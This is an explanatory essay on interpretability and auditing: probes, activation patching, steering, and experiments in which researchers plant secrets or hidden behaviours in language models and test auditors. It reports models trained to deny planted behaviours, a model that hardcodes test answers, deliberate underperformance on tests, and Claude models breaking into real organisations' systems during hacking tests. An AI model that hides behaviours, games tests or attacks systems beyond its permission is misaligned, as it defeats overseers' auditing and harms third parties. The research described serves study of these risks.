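Villuri and colleagues give a second warning that is harder to dismiss. When they had models write their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness better than a probe did. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict marking, the AUC was 0.947 for the text features and 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the text. The names of spouses and record labels leave less room for such clues, but a text-only baseline would test this.

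### Detecting whether a text is a test

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared probes with models' answers on whether a text comes from a test of an AI system or from ordinary use. A model that recognises tests could behave differently in them. Manek used 400 texts, half of each kind, and 11 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and built the probes from differences between average activations on a separate set of 203 prompt pairs.

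The probe for the smallest Llama model had an AUC of 0.873, but the model's answers were right only 51 percent of the time. Two small Qwen models had probe AUCs of 0.79 and answered slightly below chance. Manek concludes that models generally represent the distinction better than they express it. Exceptions included the smallest Gemma model, which got 77 percent right with a probe AUC of 0.756.

However, an AUC and an accuracy aren't directly comparable, as the always-YES model shows. We would need the AUC of the small Qwen models' logits, which Manek didn't measure, to tell whether the models were concealing the distinction or just had a badly placed cutoff. The smallest Llama model also gave a usable answer for only 60 percent of the texts.

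### The dead salmon and the random network

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009) reports a famous false positive in neuroscience. Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what those people were feeling. They divided the scan into 8,064 small cubes and compared each cube's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. In 16 cubes, several of them inside the salmon's brain cavity, the signal changed by an amount that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

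With 8,064 tests, we would expect about eight such results by chance alone. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active cubes remained, even at a much more lenient threshold. They wanted other researchers to make this correction, which many were leaving out. But a strict threshold also hides real effects, as Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Go Figure*, so an effect that misses the threshold isn't necessarily zero.

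Probe studies also involve many comparisons, between layers, token positions and properties. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an equivalent of the salmon, a network with the design of BERT, an early language model, but with random weights, so it had learned nothing. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe to predict whether each was positive or negative. The probe did better than chance on sentences it hadn't seen.

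A probe can decode sentiment from the activations of a network with random weights. Such a network still turns different words into different vectors, so "awful" and "wonderful" produce different activations, and a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn which activations go with praise. Unlike the salmon's signal, which was noise, this signal can be real, but it doesn't show that the network had worked out the sentiment.

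One remedy is to compare the trained network with random versions of itself. If a probe scores 85 percent on the trained network and 70 percent on a random one, most of its improvement over guessing doesn't come from what the model learned. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" recommends repeating this comparison with many random versions. If the trained network beats all 20 random versions in a test, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21. In standard analyses, this test eliminated some findings and made many others much smaller.

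### Controls for the probe and for the text

A powerful probe may also do the work itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe predicts whether each word is a noun, a verb or something else. For the control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and uses that label wherever the word occurs. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out, the probe's selectivity is then

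selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, a complex probe that scores 97 percent on the real task and 90 percent on the control has a selectivity of only 7 points. A linear probe that scores 96 and 70 percent has a selectivity of 26 points, so its success is stronger evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy when predicting parts of speech.

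A simpler control is to shuffle the labels among the examples. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for networks trained to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd or even (parity). Probes with the real labels were almost 100 percent accurate, while those with shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50 percent.

Shuffling the labels wouldn't have shown that the network was random, though, because its probe would still have done better than chance with the real labels and no better than chance with the shuffled ones. A researcher needs the shuffled labels to show that the probe isn't fitting a pattern that doesn't exist, and the random network to show that the pattern isn't just a feature of the text.

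For the second purpose, it often helps to predict the same thing from the text alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) did this when predicting whether small models would answer questions correctly. The activations improved accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over simple features of the question, such as its category, a difference within the noise. Another probe was 98 percent accurate at detecting questions about events after the model's training data ended, but text features reached about 95 percent, mainly because the questions mentioned the year.

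### A direction that depends on the prompt

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applied such controls to the probes meant to detect whether a text is a test. Researchers build these probes from prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use, and they must choose the wording of both. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the rest of the text identical.

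Earlier studies had disagreed about whether the probes work better on larger models. On four Qwen models, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 depending on the wording. It was positive for 21 of the pairs and negative for 15. Four models are very few for a correlation, but Noël also found both positive and negative correlations in two other model families. The trend for a given wording was also much the same across different halves of the test texts.

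The wording changed the directions themselves. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Directions built with the same wording from different texts had a similarity of 0.9995, while those built with different wordings averaged 0.37. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variation in scores. Averaging over more wordings would help in comparing the models, while collecting more test texts would hardly help. On generous assumptions, a fair comparison would need about nine wordings.

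The test texts also had a problem, because the ones labelled as tests were multiple-choice questions and the others were ordinary user requests. A classifier that only counted words could separate the two groups with an AUC of 0.993.

To see how much this mattered, Noël randomly swapped the labels within the pairs of prompts used for Manek's probes. The resulting directions contained no information about testing, but they still achieved 70 to 116 percent of the published scores, measured as the distance of the AUC from 0.5. For the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, Manek reported an AUC of 0.69, and the directions from swapped labels reached 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the prompt format. When two sets of texts look so different, many directions will separate them to some extent, and choosing the best layer raises the score further.

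Noël concludes that these scores are poor evidence about whether models can recognise tests, not that models can't. Earlier work on 15 models found that larger ones score higher, and that finding held after the one correction Noël could make to it.

### Many probes fit the same data

A probe that passes all these controls may still track a different property from the one it is named for. Suppose the first number in a model's activation is positive for true statements and the second is positive for statements that most people believe. Researchers have to train probes on settled facts, which most people get right, so a probe could classify them perfectly using either number or both. Probes that used different numbers would give different results only on popular misconceptions.

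"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" calls this underspecification, meaning that the data fit several explanations equally well and more data of the same kind won't separate them. The two models of the patients in the third section had the same problem, though the evidence there was behavioural. Internal access gives richer evidence, but that evidence may still fit more than one explanation.

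Role-play is a good way to separate truth from the concepts that usually accompany it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models speak as characters who reject plain facts, such as conspiracy theorists, and checked 8,916 of the replies by hand. They then tested eight probes from earlier studies, many of which failed, particularly at distinguishing right from wrong answers given by the same character. The researchers want training data in which truth no longer coincides with other concepts.

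*What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that even a probe that detects the right property doesn't show that the model uses it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one set of probes on what models know about whether a maths problem can be solved, and another on what they say about it. Both sets worked, but what the models say was easier to decode in every model. The two directions had low similarity, so the study concludes that models represent what they know and what they say separately. That may be right, but Noël's directions for a single concept also had low similarity when only the wording changed.

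### When a representation counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet before we call it a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

The first condition is accuracy, which means that what researchers decode should mostly be true, at least for statements on which the model ought to have true beliefs. If its beliefs were mostly false, they couldn't help explain why it performs so well. Researchers can check accuracy only where people already agree on the truth. That rules out statements like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", the kind on which we would most like to know what a model believes.

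Researchers can check whether a model's decoded beliefs are coherent without knowing which ones are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that is 70 percent confident that it is even should be 30 percent confident that it is odd. Rewording a statement also shouldn't change the decoded belief, and the same probe should work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".

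Uniformity requires that researchers can decode beliefs about cities, numbers and people in the same way. Without it, they would have no reason to trust a probe on a subject where they couldn't check it. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for the researchers' convenience. A model could track the truth differently in each subject, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth. The different directions that Marks and Tegmark found for affirmative and negated statements are weak evidence that models work this way.

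The last condition is use, which means that the model should rely on the representation when it produces text. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers changed its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and it recommended a newspaper instead, that would be evidence of use. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. A model trying to deceive someone would also do better with true beliefs.

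Herrmann and Levinstein turned to internals partly because they thought models' behaviour offered too little evidence. They wrote in 2024 that models don't plan far ahead or act on the world, and can't be paid for winning a bet. Agents now carry out long plans and act on the world, so their behaviour is much better evidence than models' behaviour was then. The four conditions are still a useful standard for probes, though few probe results meet all of them. For instance, Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question and didn't test related facts, so their study gives much stronger evidence of accuracy than of coherence.

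The always-YES model does fairly well by this standard. Its probe was accurate and worked on logical structures that weren't in the probe's training data, which is some evidence of uniformity within logic. The logits also varied with the verdict, and the verdict showed in the model's answers once the prompt included worked examples. But Villuri and colleagues did not alter the activations, so they can't tell whether the signal their probe detected moved the logits.

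## Experiments that change internal activations

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a signal that a model encodes but doesn't use to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Researchers test whether a model uses a signal they have decoded by changing the signal and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### Lesions and stimulation

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings, and much of their evidence about causes comes from brain damage and electrical stimulation. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had lost nearly all speech but still understood other people, and found damage in the left frontal lobe. In the twentieth century Wilder Penfield stimulated the brains of awake patients during surgery, and could make a hand move or stop a patient from speaking. Both methods are imprecise, because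 a stroke rarely damages just one area, the brain reorganises afterwards, and electric current spreads.

Ablation, which removes something from a model's activations, resembles a brain lesion, and steering, which adds something, resembles brain stimulation. Researchers can target both interventions exactly, undo them instantly and repeat them on the same input. They can also copy an activation from one run of a model into another, a method called activation patching that has no real equivalent in brains. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) discuss an experiment that replaced one concept inside a model with another, and they describe it as still "a dream for neuroscientists".

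### Patching one factual question

*PatchLens* (2026) explains activation patching with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, gets "Paris" and saves the activations. The Colosseum prompt gives "Rome". The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt, but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation was enough to produce that answer in this context. If it doesn't, the information that distinguishes the two prompts was somewhere else.

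Researchers usually repeat this copying at many layers and tokens, because some successes are trivial. Copying the last token's activation at the last layer must produce "Paris", since the model computes its logits from that activation. Copying the activations of the landmark's name at the first layer is nearly the same as changing the question. Results between these two extremes are more informative because they show how far the information has travelled through the model.

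A variant called causal tracing damages the prompt instead of using a second one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, which falls to 0.001 when researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". They then restore some of the original activations and calculate how much of the loss this recovers:

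(P restored − P noised) / (P original − P noised)

If restoring one part of the network raised the probability to 0.5, for example, the score would be 0.499/0.922, or about 0.54.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation can remove a whole component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average, or it can remove only one direction from an activation. Suppose an activation h is (2, 1), and training a probe for the concept "Paris" has given the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). The amount of h along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2v from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which contains nothing along v. If the model can still answer questions about Paris, either it didn't need that direction at that point in the network or it had a substitute.

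Steering adds a multiple of v instead. Adding 3v to the original activation gives (3.8, 3.4), which raises the amount along v from 2 to 5. The team that compared a model's activations when it was lying and when it was telling the truth also used steering. According to Scientific American, adding the pattern for truthfulness to the model's activations made the model more honest.

A large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction will change what it writes, so steering experiments need a control. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared each direction of interest with 50 random directions and with 50 made by randomly splitting the texts of each class into two groups and subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. A direction passes only if it changes the answer more than nearly all of these controls do.

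### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a grid, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from past games, without giving it the board or the rules. They trained a probe on the model's activations and could decode which discs were on which squares.

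The model might still have chosen its moves by some other method. Li and colleagues therefore altered its activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one of the discs. The model's predicted moves then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so games memorised from the training data can't explain the result.

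Othello-GPT is good evidence that a network trained only to predict text can build and use a model of what the text is about. But it is a very favourable case, because the researchers knew exactly what to look for. Kniazev and Fijalkow (*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, 2026) trained an eight-layer network on records of people or programs solving Sudoku puzzles step by step, and found that it represented larger substructures of the board rather than each cell separately. Someone who tried to edit the network's representation of one cell at a time, as in the Othello experiments, might have wrongly concluded that it had no model of the board.

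### How a model adds two numbers

Researchers can also use interventions to check a model's description of its own method. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model added 36 and 59. They built a more interpretable substitute for parts of the network, mapped how its features affected one another, and tested their account by changing features in the original model.

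The researchers found that the model used two parallel paths to add the two numbers. One estimated the sum. The other worked out the last digit from the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1.

The answer 95 fits both methods, so only the internal evidence could show the mismatch. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately, by getting sums right. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to cases in which people invent explanations for their own behaviour. In experiments on choice blindness, for example, people tricked about which option they chose often give reasons for a choice they never made.

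### Where a fact is and where to change it

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims". This is fair for claims that an edit changed an answer, since researchers can run the same input with and without the edit. How the model normally produces that answer is much harder to establish.

ROME, a method for replacing facts, alters weights at a single layer, on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. In GPT-J it uses layer 6 by default, because causal tracing had on average pointed to the early layers. Hase and colleagues tested the assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing score with the success of an edit there. They measured success by how much the edit raised the probability of a chosen false answer, as a share of the largest possible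 increase.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing scores and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on the facts that tracing had located there. At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing scores raised this only to 94.8 percent.

These figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they appear. Edits achieved 99 percent of the possible increase at layer 6, and over 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The main finding is that an edit at almost any layer can override a fact. Because an edit can do this without changing the place where the model stored the fact, a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored where researchers made the edit.

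Hase and colleagues also tried a form of editing designed to resemble tracing. They damaged the subject of the prompt and trained the model to give the right answer anyway. This time the tracing scores were related to editing success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the scores to choose a layer.

### Two paths to the same answer

Ablation can fail in the opposite way, by making an important part look unimportant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1.

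| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

If two parts of a network can each produce the same behaviour on their own, removing only one of them leaves the behaviour unchanged. A researcher who ablated one part at a time would therefore conclude that the network needs neither. Philosophers call this kind of redundancy overdetermination. It also occurs in real language models, where researchers call it the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace those it lost.

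Looking for the smallest set of parts that reproduces the behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because A and B each reproduce it perfectly alone and nothing in the network favours one over the other. Setting either part to 1 when the input is 0 does help, because the output changes in both cases, and the only explanation that fits all the results is that the network uses both parts.

### Edits that work for the wrong reason

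A patch may produce the expected answer through a path that the model doesn't normally use. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" cites work by Makelov and colleagues on this illusion, which can occur when researchers patch only one direction within an activation.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, which are (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum. The first number depends on the landmark, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both, but any positive value would make the model answer "Paris". The model normally gets its answers in some other way.

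Now suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal direction, which weights the two numbers equally. The two activations differ along this direction, so copying the Eiffel Tower's value into the Colosseum run changes the activation to (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the model answers "Paris". The patch turned on a switch that is normally off, using a difference in a number the model ignores, so it only appears to have found where the model stores the landmark's city. Patching each number separately would have revealed this, since neither patch would have changed the answer.

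The problem gets worse if researchers allow more complicated ways of matching activations to concepts. Researchers using causal abstraction propose an algorithm, such as "identify the landmark, then look up its city", and search for a mapping between its steps and the network's activations. They then change the activations mapped to a step and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly general assumptions, arbitrarily complex mappings can fit any algorithm to any network, including one with random weights.

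The rough reason is that an activation often contains enough information to work out the whole input. A sufficiently flexible mapping could recover that input, run the proposed algorithm itself, and then set the activation to whatever value makes the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. The mapping would then perform all the relevant computation, much as a powerful probe can perform the computation that researchers attribute to the model.

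### Narrowing the field

Interventions are still useful, because the proof relies on mappings of unlimited flexibility, and researchers can require simple ones, such as a single direction chosen before the test. They can also vary the interventions. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" points out that adding a new kind of test can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, as setting A and B to 1 did in the example above.

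More than one explanation may remain. In the network with two paths, we knew in advance which tests would separate the candidates. In a large model, backup pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and then most of the work is finding the right tests. The assumption that the model works in a simple way could also be wrong. Still, an explanation that uses a fixed, simple mapping to predict the effects of many different edits is much harder to get by accident than one that predicts the effect of a single patch.

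### Swapping a spider for an ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) is the strongest causal study of that year, and it uses both restrictions. It looks for the internal concepts that a model can put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, the method finds a direction at each layer. A small push along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, either immediately or later. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 ordinary prompts, so the directions were fixed before any of the tests and not tailored to them.

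Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it showed up strongly in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, leaving everything else unchanged. For example, an activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". After the swap, the model answered 6.

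Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. If the first swap worked only because the direction for "ant" already contained some of the direction for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The difference suggests that the model works out the animal before the number of legs.

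The same edit should work for different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. But over a wider set of countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present. The swaps worked worst with numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or because the swapped directions don't match how it represents them.

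### Information that is present but not used

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, and it could still spot a French sentence inserted into the text.

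They could decode "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so a probe would have given the same result each time. But changing the signal affected only some of the answers. Whether a model uses a piece of encoded knowledge may therefore depend on the task.

Another test gives a more direct reason for caution about probes. The researchers built probes for the unstated middle steps by averaging activations over differently worded prompts. Only about 10 to 15 percent of each probe's variance lay along their word directions. Swapping just that part changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the rest changed it as predicted in 28 percent of trials, and in only 6 percent when the researchers held the word directions fixed. So most of what these probes detected had little effect on the answer.

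Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active word directions at every token, over a range of layers. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step almost to zero, but hardly changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On TriviaQA, where the model must write the answer itself, the ablated Sonnet 4.5 scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5. A researcher using only multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the ablation did almost no damage.

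Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who wrote one of the external commentaries, reproduced the core findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, so they are probably not specific to Claude. But on some prompts in Qwen, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step. A simpler explanation is therefore possible, in which the model combines a general "Frenchness" with a request for a capital and never identifies the country as a separate step. Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely overall, given the difference in depth in Sonnet 4.5. He also notes that the directions are only approximations, so ablating one will remove only part of a concept and may disturb other things.

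The swaps come close to showing knowledge in the most demanding sense from the first section, but the researchers exchanged concepts rather than whole propositions. They did not, for example, find a representation of "spiders have eight legs" and change it from true to false.

Laubrock studied whole statements, including negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in all six base models (models before any fine-tuning). Several of these models still answered poorly when asked whether the statements were true, and fine-tuning largely fixed this. To find out what had changed, Laubrock patched activations between the same model before and after fine-tuning. From the middle layers onwards, the improvement was in the activations for the words after the statement, where the model turns what it has read into an answer.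 In earlier layers, the activations for the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested this way.

When Laubrock asked language models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts, fine-tuned models were on average worse at telling than their base versions, although probes still separated the texts well. Some models rated the human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts, which changing the cutoff can't fix. Training one base model on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts improved its answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them for chat messages. This is probably because some features that suggest an AI author in news are more typical of people in chats.

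## Investigations of whole models, with planted secrets and in real incidents

Each experiment in the last two sections looked for something specific, such as whether a statement was true or which disc was on a square. An auditor inspecting a whole model may not know what to look for or whether there is anything to find. Suppose one auditor studies a model's activations and reports a hidden preference, while another talks to the model and finds nothing. Without further evidence, we can't tell which is right.

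### Secrets with an answer key

Researchers can train a fact, preference or habit into a model and then ask auditors to find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can mark each auditor's answer right or wrong. They can also give every method the same model, hints and number of guesses. If a method also "finds" the secret in the original model, before the secret was trained in, it must be detecting something other than what they planted.

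In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of secret. One model knew a secret word, such as "gold", and gave hints about it without ever writing it. Another received an encoded instruction with each question, for example to reply in Polish, and obeyed the instruction without revealing it. A third answered questions about health and lifestyle as though the user were a woman (in another version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender. The training examples never stated the secret word or the gender, so the models had to infer them.

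The models used their secrets about as well as the original models did when the prompt stated the secret. Their behaviour therefore revealed knowledge that they denied having. In one exchange, a user asked the third model to state the user's gender, and it replied that it had no information about this. While it was writing the refusal, its activations contained strong signals of the female gender. Cywiński and colleagues chose this example for its clarity. In other cases, one of their methods turned up words for both genders.

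### Which methods found the secrets

The auditor in this study was a small language model. It was given one exchange with the secret-keeping model and whatever a particular method had extracted, and was told what kind of secret to look for. It was allowed one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction.

Most of the white-box methods turned activations from a middle layer into words. One of them computed token scores as though that layer were the last, which roughly shows what the model would have written if its processing had stopped there. The black-box methods included starting the model's reply for it and having it write the user's next message instead of its own.

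On ordinary questions, the words extracted from the activations raised the auditor's success rate in most cases. Words extracted the same way from the original models mostly didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor, so the useful signal came from the planted knowledge. The encoded instructions were a partial exception, because the original model could already decode some of them.

Black-box methods did better on direct questions about the secret, letting the auditor identify the instruction or the gender more than 90 percent of the time. White-box methods also helped, but less. The study ranks black-box methods first in all three settings, but hardly any method revealed the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Black-box methods did notably better with requests for the word in another language.

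Direct questions put white-box methods at a disadvantage, because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret. Chalmers's distinction between standing beliefs and current judgments applies here, since the weights may store the secret while the activations during a refusal contain no trace of it. A white-box method would have a better chance with a question that makes the model use the secret.

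The outcome of the contest also depended on how the researchers had planted the secret. For an earlier draft, they trained the word and gender models on only a few hundred examples, nearly all related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made white-box methods look unrealistically good at finding the word. For the later version, they mixed in at least ten times as many unrelated examples.

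### AuditBench

In another auditing contest, three out of four teams of people found a model's hidden objective. People can't repeat the contest once they know the answer, which makes it hard to compare many methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI investigator, which starts each run with no memory of earlier ones.

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some were easy to notice, such as flattering every user. Others appeared only in certain contexts, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Two learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from documents that described it. In each pair, one model denied the behaviour and the other denied it more firmly.

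The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool. Ten guesses are generous, but the investigator got the same number with every tool.

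| What the investigator had | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and a black-box tool that it had to operate itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and the same kind of tool, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and records of conversations run by an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and a version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool, which succeeded 58.0 percent of the time, had the model continue plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Its success rate was above 80 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. This makes sense because continuing a text is close to what those models did in training.

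White-box tools helped with only one of the four groups of models, those that had learned from documents and denied their behaviour less firmly. Success in this group was 40.2 percent with chat alone and averaged 46.9 percent over the five white-box tools. Steering towards honesty, one of the five, lowered success by 11 points, so the other four must have averaged about 51 percent. White-box tools made almost no difference with models that had learned from conversations and denied their behaviour less firmly. With models that denied their behaviour more firmly, the tools lowered success by nearly 4 points on average, whether the models had learned from documents or conversations.

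One of the 14 behaviours was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In a model from the most favourable group, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. A tool that broke the activations down into features raised the count to 8, because it found features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which the investigator then asked about. A tool that described activations in ordinary language raised the count to 14, and two black-box tools raised it to 15.

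No white-box tool helped find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. But when a black-box tool had the models write the user's messages, they kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

These results show which tools helped this investigator, but they don't show that black-box evidence is better in general. The black-box tools gave no advantage until a helper model wrote the prompts, even though their access to the target model stayed the same. Three of the five white-box tools took their activations from 50 general prompts, while the helper could write new prompts to follow up the investigator's current suspicion. A white-box tool with a similar helper might do much better.

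### Why useful evidence often didn't help

The investigator often didn't use its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text without a helper, it never did. When it could write the start of the model's replies, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools could also distract the investigator. It could read summaries of conversations in which Petri, the automated tester, had tried to provoke bad behaviour in each model. When it read them, it questioned the model only about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, for instance that the model wanted to preserve itself. It found excessive concern for animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 when it had only chat. But the summaries helped it notice models that deferred to users who were wrong, which it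 found in 41 runs instead of 17.

Steering towards honesty did the most damage. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time looking into them. A researcher with only such a confession and no answer key might well have believed it.

Investigators can have good evidence and still not work out which behaviour it is evidence of. One model handled impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the particular tests, and then presented this as a full solution. Its activations contained features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the investigator went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. Investigators could also misread black-box clues. Summaries of another model's conversations described how its enthusiasm grew from message to message, and the investigator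 interpreted this as flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that it is easy to check a hypothesis against the evidence but hard to think of the right one among so many.

A more capable investigator would probably make better use of the same clues. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it came out, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of helper may matter less as investigators improve.

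### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find in a model's internals. Training a model on one narrow subject changes a small, readable part of its representations, and some researchers have used those changes to infer the subject of the training. A habit that emerges over months of varied training could be spread more thinly through the network. Cywiński and colleagues raise the same concern about the secrets they planted, each through a single round of fine-tuning.

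Natural behaviours could also be easier to find in some respects. Researchers trained the AuditBench models not to admit to their behaviour, while a model that acquired a bad behaviour by accident may have no tendency to deny it. The scoring also covers only planted behaviours. Llama already had quirks before this training, so an investigator could find a real problem and get no credit.

The best method also depends on what the model is hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another contest in which black-box access was not enough to identify models deliberately underperforming on tests. Such a model hides an ability, and an auditor who sees a wrong answer can't easily tell whether the model could have done better. I think AuditBench is good evidence that auditors should try many varied prompts before they turn to activations, but weak evidence about how often either approach would succeed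 on a model with a problem nobody planted.

### Incidents without an answer key

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. It later found a fourth incident. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In much of their written reasoning, the models described what they found online as a simulation, so Anthropic at first concluded that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew this conclusion and wrote that it should not have made such a strong claim based solely on what Claude said it believed.

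What the models believed affects what needs fixing. Better information should stop a model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise, but it may not stop one that suspects the company is real and attacks anyway.

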